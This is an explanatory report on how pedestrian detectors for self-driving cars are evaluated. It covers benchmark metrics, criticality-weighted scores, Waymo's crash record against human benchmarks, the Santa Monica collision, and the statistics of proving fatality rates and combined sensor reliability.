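Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that overlap also ignores the direction of an error. If a lorry 8 metres long is 20 metres ahead, placing it 2 metres too near or too far away gives the same IoU of 0.6, but only placing it too far away makes the car overestimate the room it has to stop.

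Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Both precision and recall depend on the confidence threshold. In this invented example, the images contain four people, and the threshold drops in each row just enough to admit one more detection.

| Threshold | New detection | Precision | Recall |
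|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Correct | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Correct | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | False alarm | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Correct | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | False alarm | 60% | 75% |

Average precision summarises such a table in one number. The version in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* averages the best precision the detector achieves at or above each of eleven recall levels, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Here that precision is 100% for the six levels up to 50%, 75% for the next two, and zero for the last three, because the detector never finds the fourth person. The average is about 68%. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this score over all kinds of object, so it can rise when a detector gets better at detecting lorries but worse at detecting people.

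Pedestrian benchmarks mostly use the log-average miss rate instead. If *m*₁ to *m*₉ are the miss rates at its nine threshold settings, it equals

exp((ln *m*₁ + … + ln *m*₉)/9)

If the nine miss rates were 40, 30, 24, 19, 15, 12, 10, 8 and 6%, the log-average miss rate would be 15.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 18.2%. Averaging the logarithms gives more influence to the low miss rates, which occur at the thresholds that allow the most false alarms.

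Even the strictest of the nine settings allows one false alarm per hundred images, which is one every five seconds for the camera used for EuroCity Persons, which recorded 20 images a second. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* says that finding about 90% of people is acceptable for driver assistance only if there are practically no false alarms. Tracking and other sensors can remove many false alarms before the car brakes, but the score doesn't show how many people the whole system would still detect.

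### Who is in the "reasonable" subset

Published results usually cover only a "reasonable" subset of the people in the test images. In Caltech, an older American benchmark, this means people at least 50 pixels tall and less than 35% hidden, according to *SADet* (2020). CityPersons uses nearly the same limits, and EuroCity Persons requires more than 40 pixels and less than 40% hidden. The benchmarks ignore everyone else, so finding or missing them doesn't change a detector's score. EuroCity Persons also ignores people behind glass, and it ignores cyclists and other riders when scoring pedestrian detection.

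The limits were probably meant to leave out people no detector could fairly be expected to find, but they don't separate people in danger from people who are safe. In the CityPersons images, an adult 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall, so one at the 50-pixel limit is more than 80 metres away. But the limit on how much of a person can be hidden applies at any distance. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which the subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

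### How good are the results, and how old are the images?

The table gives log-average miss rates for strong detectors. In EuroCity Persons, "heavily hidden" means that 40% to 80% of the person is hidden, while in CityPersons it means that at least 35% is hidden.

| Benchmark | Detector | Reasonable subset | Heavily hidden people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | SADet, 2020 | 3.8% | – |
| CityPersons | F2DNet, 2022 | 8.7% | 32.6% |
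| CityPersons | CLASP, 2026 | 9.2% | about 37% |
| EuroCity Persons, day | SPNet, 2020 | 4.2% | 21.6% |
| EuroCity Persons, night | SPNet, 2020 | 6.6% | 23.1% |

*CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026) presents CLASP, a general training method for images of people, so CLASP's slightly worse result than F2DNet's doesn't mean that pedestrian detection got worse. The EuroCity Persons results are the final standings of a competition that no longer accepts entries, as listed in Eurocity Persons Dataset's *Detection benchmark*. When the daytime test also included smaller and more heavily hidden people, the winner's miss rate rose from 4.2% to 13.9%.

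Researchers still test detectors on old images. Caltech's date from 2009 or earlier, and *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) already considered results on Caltech close to saturated. *CityPersons* (2017) added boxes to Cityscapes, a collection published in 2016, so its street scenes are at least ten years old and predate the hire scooters now common in European cities. *DensePed-Lite* (September 2026) tests a new detector on CityPersons and finds that the improvement is mainly in detecting partly hidden people.

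Small differences between published scores mean little. Feifel and colleagues trained each of four detector designs 11 times, changing only the random starting values. One design averaged 10.5% on the reasonable subset, but its best run scored 9.6%, so a researcher who trained it once could have reported either figure. The team also chose the best stage of each training run using the same images that supplied the final score, which makes a detector look better than it would on new images. EuroCity Persons avoided this by withholding the annotations for its test images and limiting how often researchers could submit results.

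### When a better score means a less safe detector

Suppose two detectors process images of 1,000 people. One misses 50 people, all far away, and the other misses 10, all directly ahead of the car. The second has better recall, 99% compared with 95%, but the first is safer. If 40 people were directly ahead, the second detector missed a quarter of them. The second detector is worse if a miss directly ahead counts more than five times as much as a miss far away. Distant misses still matter at high speed, or if the detector keeps missing the same person as the car approaches.

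Liao and colleagues found a case in which a driving system's detection score got worse while its planned paths got safer. They retrained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving system, with an extra penalty for errors on the side of an object nearest the car. Its overall detection score on nuScenes fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Both figures are averages over ten training runs, so luck in a single run can't explain the change.

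In earlier simulations, the same researchers compared several scores with how often a simulated car crashed. The absolute value of the correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for nuScenes' overall score and 0.93 for a score that also depends on whether predicted boxes cover the near side of each object, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Ordinary scores were therefore related to safety, though less closely than a score designed for the purpose. These figures may not hold on real roads.

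### Sorting errors into eight kinds

Feifel and colleagues, some of them engineers at Opel, propose dividing misses into five categories and false alarms into three. Their paper and the newest detectors it covers date from 2022, though the paper reached a wider audience in November 2025.

The method uses image segmentation, in which annotators label every pixel. The labels identify what each pixel belongs to, such as a car, a plant or a person, and distinguish one person from another. For each person, the method first calculates how much of the full-body box that person's pixels fill. If they fill less than 60%, something may be hiding the person, and the labels of the other pixels in the box show whether it is an object, other people or both. The method treats everyone else as clearly visible and sorts them by their height in the image.

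| Category | Rule | People in the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground miss | Clearly visible, at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background miss | Clearly visible, under 190 pixels tall | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Hidden by objects or cut off by the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Hidden by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Hidden by both | 130 |
| Scale error | False box centred on a person but the wrong size | – |
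| Localisation error | Other false box with an IoU of at least 0.25 with a person | – |
| Ghost detection | Any other false box | – |

Foreground misses and ghost detections matter most in this scheme. A ghost detection could make the car brake unnecessarily, whereas a badly sized box still marks where a person is.

The 190-pixel limit is based on a car's stopping distance. At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), with poor grip, a car needs about 12 metres to brake, and it travels up to 4 metres more during a processing delay of 0.4 seconds. Feifel and colleagues add a 2-metre margin and the 4 metres between the car's rear axle and its front, for a total of 22 metres. At that distance, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels high.

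Using height in place of distance has a serious flaw because it treats short people as farther away than they are. A child 1.1 metres tall at 22 metres is about 123 pixels high, so missing the child counts as a background miss. The child enters the foreground only at about 14 metres. The right height cutoff also depends on speed, because at 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, where an adult is about 93 pixels high. Feifel and colleagues expect that measured distances would improve the sorting.

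The new categories change the ranking of the four designs. The table shows log-average miss rates, averaged over the 11 training runs. In the last column, the nine thresholds depend only on ghost detections, so other false alarms don't count against a detector.

| Design | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
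| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The designs in second and last place on the reasonable subset swap places in the final column. The same design comes first in both, but the margins of error are wide enough that the top two in the final column may be equally good. Scores on the reasonable subset mostly reflected how well the detectors found people in the background, who made up more than three-quarters of those clearly visible.

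The researchers also looked for the highest threshold at which each detector missed as few foreground people as it could. Of the 44 trained detectors, 37 could find all 348 people, and the other seven each missed one even with the threshold at 0.01. At these thresholds, even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image, or nearly ten a second at 20 images a second. A detector that finds all 348 people in a test could still miss almost 1% of such people in general.

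### Weighting people by danger

Scoring by category still counts every foreground pedestrian equally, including one walking away from the road. Other researchers weight each object by its criticality, meaning how much failing to perceive it would endanger someone. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) adds up weights for an object's distance, whether it is on a collision course, and the time left before a collision, then uses the totals to calculate recall. If a detector finds nine people weighted 0.1 each and misses one weighted 1, ordinary recall is 90%, but weighted recall is 0.9/1.9, or 47%.

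*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025, first written in 2020) bases its score on how completely and accurately a system detects and tracks objects. It lowers the score if detection is slow, then multiplies it by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

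In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist near the car's path. The researchers had raised the speeds in the scene to make a collision possible. Across longer KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN had a much higher mean average precision (mAP) than YOLOv3 (0.64 versus 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 versus 0.48).

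Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, from the same laboratory in Tübingen, multiply an object's criticality by the severity of a collision with it. For a vehicle on a collision course, with *T* seconds left, the criticality is

*C* = 1/(1 + e^(3(*T* − 2.5)))

which gives 0.82 at two seconds and 0.18 at three. The method also considers near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian has a criticality of 1 within the distance they could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres, because people can change direction suddenly. But a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 0.4 seconds, and the paper gives no formula for a pedestrian farther ahead.

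Severity comes from a statistical model of real crashes. The chance that a pedestrian aged *A* dies or is seriously injured when hit at *V* km/h is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where

*x* = −2.9893 + 0.0013*V*² + 0.0286*A*

For a 40-year-old, this chance is about 80% at 50 km/h and 34% at 30 km/h. EPSM converts these chances into severities of 0.64 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To score a whole scene, the method adds up the danger from missed objects, giving the worst a weight of 16 and the second worst a weight of 4, and divides by a similar sum of criticalities. It subtracts the result from 1 to get an object score, which it combines with a score for lane detection.

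The test used 4,995 moments from 159 simulated crashes, with detections simulated by a program that missed objects at realistic rates. In one example, the car failed to detect a vehicle coming from the left. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles approached each other, while F1, an average of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that the formula responds to danger as intended, but the test is weak evidence of how it would work for people, because the crashes were between vehicles and no real detector was tested.

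In September 2026 the laboratory proposed a measure for people. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a pedestrian's position and direction, and a brisk speed of 2.8 m/s, to map everywhere the pedestrian could reach within a set time. The pedestrian counts as critical if this area overlaps the area the car could reach. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance also counts as critical, which covers the person EPSM's circle leaves out.

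They tested it on more than five million labelled objects from the same collection of simulated crashes. The table compares its results on pedestrians with those of three older measures.

| Measure | Critical pedestrians identified | Share of its "critical" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3% | 99% |
| Time to accident | 97% | 9% |
| Safe-distance rules (RSS) | 28% | 61% |
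| New measure | 45% | 96% |

The new measure is the best compromise but misses more than half of the critical pedestrians. The researchers also trained a random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, on objects of all kinds. It identified 94% of the critical objects, and 93% of its classifications were correct. These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers chose the model's decision threshold using the test data.

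### Can the weights be trusted?

Counting the worst miss 16 times and reducing a score to zero for a probable death are value judgments. EPSM treats any chance of death or serious injury below 50% as no predicted harm to the pedestrian. The 40-year-old hit at 30 km/h has a one-in-three chance, so EPSM's scale puts that collision in a band described as a low risk of bodywork damage, a description few people would accept.

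Using no weights amounts to choosing equal weights, which is worse because a person 80 metres away then counts as much as one at the bumper. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) concludes that the best detector depends on its intended use, which is a good reason to publish results under several sets of weights. If the same detector scores best under every plausible set, the exact weights hardly matter.

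The older measures in the September 2026 test differed widely in which pedestrians they classed as critical. But Kaul and colleagues, who proposed the braking-effort scores, found that established measures were largely redundant for vehicles in nuScenes, with rank correlations above 0.69. Both findings can be true, because measures that rank objects similarly can still have very different cutoffs between critical and harmless.

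Researchers need to know which objects were critical to check which measure is right, but there is no standard definition of "critical". The 2026 labels came partly from older measures and partly from a calculation of where each road user could go. The new measure uses a similar calculation, so the labels favored it over the other measures. The random forest was given the same positions and speeds the researchers had used to calculate the labels, so its success mainly shows that it learned to reproduce their rules.

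Ordinary scores depend on annotators too. EuroCity Persons allowed them to overlook up to 1% of people and to place each side of a box up to two pixels off. For a person 40 pixels tall and 14 wide, an annotator's box could be 44 by 18. If a detector's box were two pixels too tight on every side, it would be 36 by 10, and the IoU would be 0.45, which counts as a miss. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found cruder mistakes in the same dataset, including a scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian. Such errors matter more as detectors improve, because overlooking 1% of people is a sizeable error next to a 4% miss rate.

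Even with better annotations, a detector tested on a recording can't affect how the car was driven. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the recorded car still slows down because its driver saw her. The next images show her from a safe distance, whereas a car relying on that detector would have been closer and moving faster. SparseDrive's collision rate has the same weakness because it comes from comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, which could not respond to them. In a simulator, the car and the people can react to each other, but the sensor data are artificial, and a detector may miss simulated people more or less often than real ones.

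## What do crash records show, and how many miles are enough?

Crash records include the collisions that can happen when a driverless car fails to detect a person, which tests on recordings can't show. But these records reflect the performance of the whole car, not only its detector, and deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles are too few to measure how often a fleet causes them.

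### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo counts about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The count includes injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

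| Crashes that injured | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Anyone, seriously or fatally | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges in the last column allow for luck in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact. A fleet that had seven pedestrian crashes could have a true average of anywhere from 2.8 to 14.4 with the same cars on the same streets. Even 14.4 would be 84% below the human figure of 93. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and the dispute is mostly about whether 93 is the right number to compare with.

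### How the human benchmark is built

To build its benchmark, Waymo takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, includes only passenger vehicles, and excludes freeways. It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. This gives a higher rate than counting crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo counts vehicles in its own record too, so a benchmark based on crashes would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

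One of two adjustments that raise the human benchmark accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo multiplies the benchmark by about 1.47 (1/0.68). Without this correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer.

The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. They average two overall. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, human drivers on the same mix of streets would average five. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there.

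Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than other cars, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

### What independent researchers dispute

The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless operators had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, so the researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. These made up 22% of the crashes reported by all companies. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

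The study is inconclusive about pedestrians. Waymo's driverless cars had one reportable pedestrian crash, while about four would have matched the human rate. Waymo's rate was 0.24 times the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 1.69, so the true rate could be far lower than the human rate or somewhat higher. The result also depends on judgment, because the researchers classed 33 of the 39 pedestrian crashes across all companies as too minor to report. If they had counted three more of Waymo's, its rate would have been about the same as the human rate.

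The IIHS study is more useful for testing Waymo's benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that dividing crashes by miles isn't enough to make a comparison valid, because the result also depends on the benchmark, the place and the driving conditions. For example, without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its benchmark injury rates for human drivers nearly match the IIHS study's in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is still about 3.6 times as high, at 4.6 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.3.

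The difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and its surroundings, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, because its cars spent those years mostly in the dense city. The choice of benchmark also makes a large difference for pedestrians and cyclists, as applying the IIHS rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles shows.

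| Crashes involving | Waymo, actual | Expected on Waymo's benchmark | Expected at the IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 14 |

The IIHS rate is about the lowest defensible benchmark, because it includes suburbs where few people walk and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo still has 69% fewer pedestrian crashes than this benchmark predicts, which is unlikely to be luck (the 95% range is 37% to 88%). The cyclist figure is much less certain, because nine crashes where 14 would be expected could easily be chance. Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "93% fewer".

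Some researchers also point out that many driverless cars have nobody in them to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from all US operators with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. This is a fair objection to the overall injury figures, but it can't explain why airbags, which fire with or without passengers, deployed in 82% fewer crashes. It also doesn't apply to pedestrian injuries, since pedestrians are just as exposed to an empty car as to a full one.

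Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. If sober, attentive drivers injured pedestrians at half the average rate, Waymo's benchmark would fall from 93 to about 46, and its count of seven would be 85% lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a comparison of insurance data over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. That comparison doesn't depend on police reports, though Waymo took part in it.

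In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper wrote in Bloomberg that we don't know whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that he had compared good and bad incidents without considering how often each happens. The Argument's case is much stronger on injuries in the cities where Waymo operates. But Zipper is still right that we don't know about deaths, or about any other company's vehicles.

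### Other companies and other countries

US operators must report crashes but not mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. In the IIHS study, driverless Cruise cars had 41 police-reportable crashes and driverless Waymo cars had 64, but without Cruise's mileage we can't say which fleet was safer.

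Jang's method works without the missing mileage data by comparing the kinds of crash each group has. In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, human drivers strike another vehicle as often as another vehicle strikes them. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Without Waymo's crashes, the ratio was about one to seven, though that figure is based on few crashes. This suggests that driverless cars rarely fail to notice a vehicle ahead. The comparison provides little evidence about pedestrians, and none about how often any company's cars crash.

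A car that brakes for objects that aren't there might also produce this pattern, because other cars would hit it from behind. The IIHS results count against that explanation for Waymo. Its cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than cars driven by humans, although that difference could be due to chance.

Operators supply the crash descriptions, and they omit some details. Jang found that at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed had descriptions that didn't mention it. Separate data fields recorded the deployments, so researchers who rely on the descriptions alone will underestimate how serious some crashes were.

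For Chinese and European services, no public record appears to combine individual crash reports, driverless mileage and a local human benchmark. Europe may get one if Waymo goes ahead with its plans for London and Munich and publishes the same data there. Until then, the strong results come from one company in a few warm American cities. Waymo notes that its data include no appreciable snow.

### The child in Santa Monica

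At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north past a queue of five vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

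This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written within days of the crash, describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's account is probably more accurate, but in both, a large vehicle hid the child until she was almost in the car's path.

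KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's statement that the car detected the child and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both braked at 7 m/s², the car would have started braking about 3.6 metres before the point of impact and the human about 1.3 metres before it. Waymo's claim therefore implies that the car reacted about 0.3 seconds faster than an alert person would have, which is plausible for software.

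The detector seems to have worked, and no detector of this kind can find a child hidden behind an SUV. NHTSA's investigation instead concerns whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

A rough calculation shows how much that matters. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a drop of 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at less than √253, or 15.9 mph, and braking equally hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching her. The result is approximate because Waymo's figures are rounded and braking force takes a moment to build up, but approaching one or two miles per hour slower might have prevented the collision.

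The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, so the car's 17 mph was legal. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and a driver who had stayed at 15 mph would probably have stopped in time. Waymo's comparison appears to assume a human driver going the same speed as the car. It estimates how fast an attentive person would have reacted, but not whether a careful one would have been driving more slowly. Plenty of real drivers would have been going at least as fast as the car. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many humans.

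In September 2026 the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's investigation also covers whether the car kept to the posted speed limits and what it did after the impact.

### How many miles without a death?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for one to be statistically meaningful. A short derivation gives the number of miles needed.

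If a fleet's true rate is *r* pedestrian deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without killing a pedestrian is e^(−*rn*). That chance is about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*, and lower when *r* is higher. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing a pedestrian, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In 2023 about 7,300 pedestrians died on US roads, while vehicles covered roughly 3.2 trillion miles. That is about one death per 440 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive three times as far, about 1.3 billion miles, without a pedestrian death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse.

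Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced this argument to the debate about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They counted road deaths of all kinds, which then occurred about 1.09 times per 100 million miles, and calculated that self-driving cars would need to go 275 million miles without one. A test fleet would need years or decades to cover that distance, so they concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before the public used it. Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, but mostly while running a taxi service.

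The last column below assumes about 50 million miles a quarter, which is roughly Waymo's pace from March to June 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at more than 220 million miles in March.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed with no such event | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 1 per 2.9 million miles (Waymo's benchmark) | 9 million | about 2 weeks |
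| Anyone killed | 1 per 92 million miles | 275 million | about 16 months |
| Pedestrian killed | 1 per 440 million miles | 1.3 billion | about 6½ years |

A single death raises the required distance from 1.3 billion miles to 2.1 billion, because the upper limit becomes 4.7/*n*. It can also be hard to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). It would be correct to add that death to Waymo's total, but it would tell us very little about whether Waymo's cars detect pedestrians.

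A fleet much safer than human drivers could also fail this test. If its pedestrian death rate were 80% below the national average for human drivers, it would average 0.6 pedestrian deaths in 1.3 billion miles and have a 45% chance of at least one. But the national average includes rural roads and freeways, where few people walk. If the human rate on Waymo's streets were twice the national average, 660 million miles would be enough.

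Software changes are a deeper problem, because an update can introduce a fault that no earlier mile could have revealed. Strictly, the count of miles restarts with every release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which is reasonable because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. But the pooled record is evidence about Waymo's development process as much as about the version on the road today. The car in Santa Monica ran the fifth generation of Waymo's system, and the company is already moving to the sixth.

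Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled deploying self-driving cars early, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, against waiting years for much safer ones. It found that early deployment could prevent more harm. This is a good argument if the early cars really are slightly safer, but showing that takes far more miles than showing that a car is much safer, so a company can't use the study as a reason not to gather evidence.

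### Can two sensors shorten the test?

Engineers might hope to avoid driving a billion test miles by testing each sensor separately and multiplying the miss rates. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one person in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100 million encounters (10,000 × 10,000). By the rule of three, confirming each sensor's miss rate would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss, while confirming the pair's rate directly would take about 300 million.

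Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates gives too low a figure if even a few misses share a cause. If 1% of the camera's misses come from something that also makes the lidar miss, both fail in 0.01 × 1/10,000 of encounters, or one in a million. That is 100 times the rate for independent misses. Nearly all the joint failures come from the shared cause, so improving either sensor in other respects would barely reduce them.

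Two sensors can also miss the same person without any single cause, because some people are harder to detect than others. If one encounter in 1,000 is difficult, and each sensor misses 10% of people in difficult encounters and nobody otherwise, each misses one person in 10,000 overall. Even if the sensors err independently within the difficult encounters, both miss 1% of those people, or one person in 100,000 overall.

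Many things could cause camera and lidar detection to fail together. Fog weakens both sensors, a parked van hides a child from every sensor on the car, and the same annotators may have overlooked the same kinds of people in both sets of training data. If one program merges the two sensors' results, a bug in that program can discard a person both sensors detected.

Engineers can measure the overlap between the two sensors' misses, but this takes as many encounters as testing the sensors together. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the camera's misses are shared, they need about 300 camera misses, all of which the lidar caught. If the camera misses once in 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 misses takes three million encounters, the same number needed to test the two sensors together for a joint miss rate of one in a million. To support the figure of one in 100 million, they would need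 30,000 camera misses and 300 million encounters.

A second sensor is still useful, because a joint miss rate of one in a million is 100 times lower than one in 10,000. But a developer can't claim the lower rate without data from both sensors working side by side.

### Why crash totals can't isolate the detector

Many crashes in a company's record have nothing to do with detection. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). That month in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the crash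 report, which lists a serious injury to the cyclist.

Crash records can omit detection failures. If a car fails to detect a man at the kerb and he steps back, no crash occurs. Low speeds, cautious planning and strict obedience to traffic lights also keep the crash rate down, so a car that drives slowly with a mediocre detector could have a better record than a faster one with an excellent detector.

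Even a large change in how often the detector misses people may not show up in crash totals. In an invented example, a fleet has 100 pedestrian crashes, of which 10 followed a miss and 90 involved people the car detected too late to avoid. If a software update tripled the misses, the total over the same distance would rise to about 120. Two totals of that size often differ by 20 through chance alone, so the increase would not be clear evidence that the detector had become worse.

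### What simulation and near misses add

Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare event thousands of times. They could rerun the Santa Monica crash with the girl emerging a tenth of a second earlier, or with the car at 15 mph, to see how close it came to being harmless or fatal. To get a crash rate, they multiply the chance of a collision in each kind of scenario by how often that scenario occurs on real roads, then add the results. The total leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is.

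Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in the place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A car that doesn't speed or run red lights will not start most of these crashes, so the 82% is better evidence of skill in an emergency than the perfect score. Neither figure shows how well the detector would work on real sensor data.

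Near misses on the road are far more common than crashes. The percentage uncertainty in a count shrinks in proportion to the square root of the count, so a count of seven is uncertain by about 75% either way, and a count of 700 by about 8%. A developer could therefore spot a deteriorating detector much sooner by counting the times a car first detected a pedestrian too late for comfortable braking than by counting crashes. This works only if near misses and crashes rise and fall together. Waymo's cars might, for instance, have more apparent near misses but fewer collisions than human drivers because they brake harder and sooner.

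Many near-miss measures rely on hard braking, so they leave out the most dangerous failures, in which the car never detects a person and doesn't brake for them. Finding these failures and comparing groups of people fairly both require independently labelled recordings.

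## What must a developer show before the detector is used on public roads?

The law requires much less than good engineering practice does. No US federal rule requires the maker of a driverless car to show that the car can recognise people, and carmakers won't have to meet the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) until 2029 at the earliest. European rules require driverless cars to detect pedestrians but set no maximum miss rate. Voluntary engineering standards call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

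### The US standard for emergency braking

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted its automatic emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph). In the track tests, which go up to 65 km/h, the car must warn the driver and then avoid touching a pedestrian dummy.

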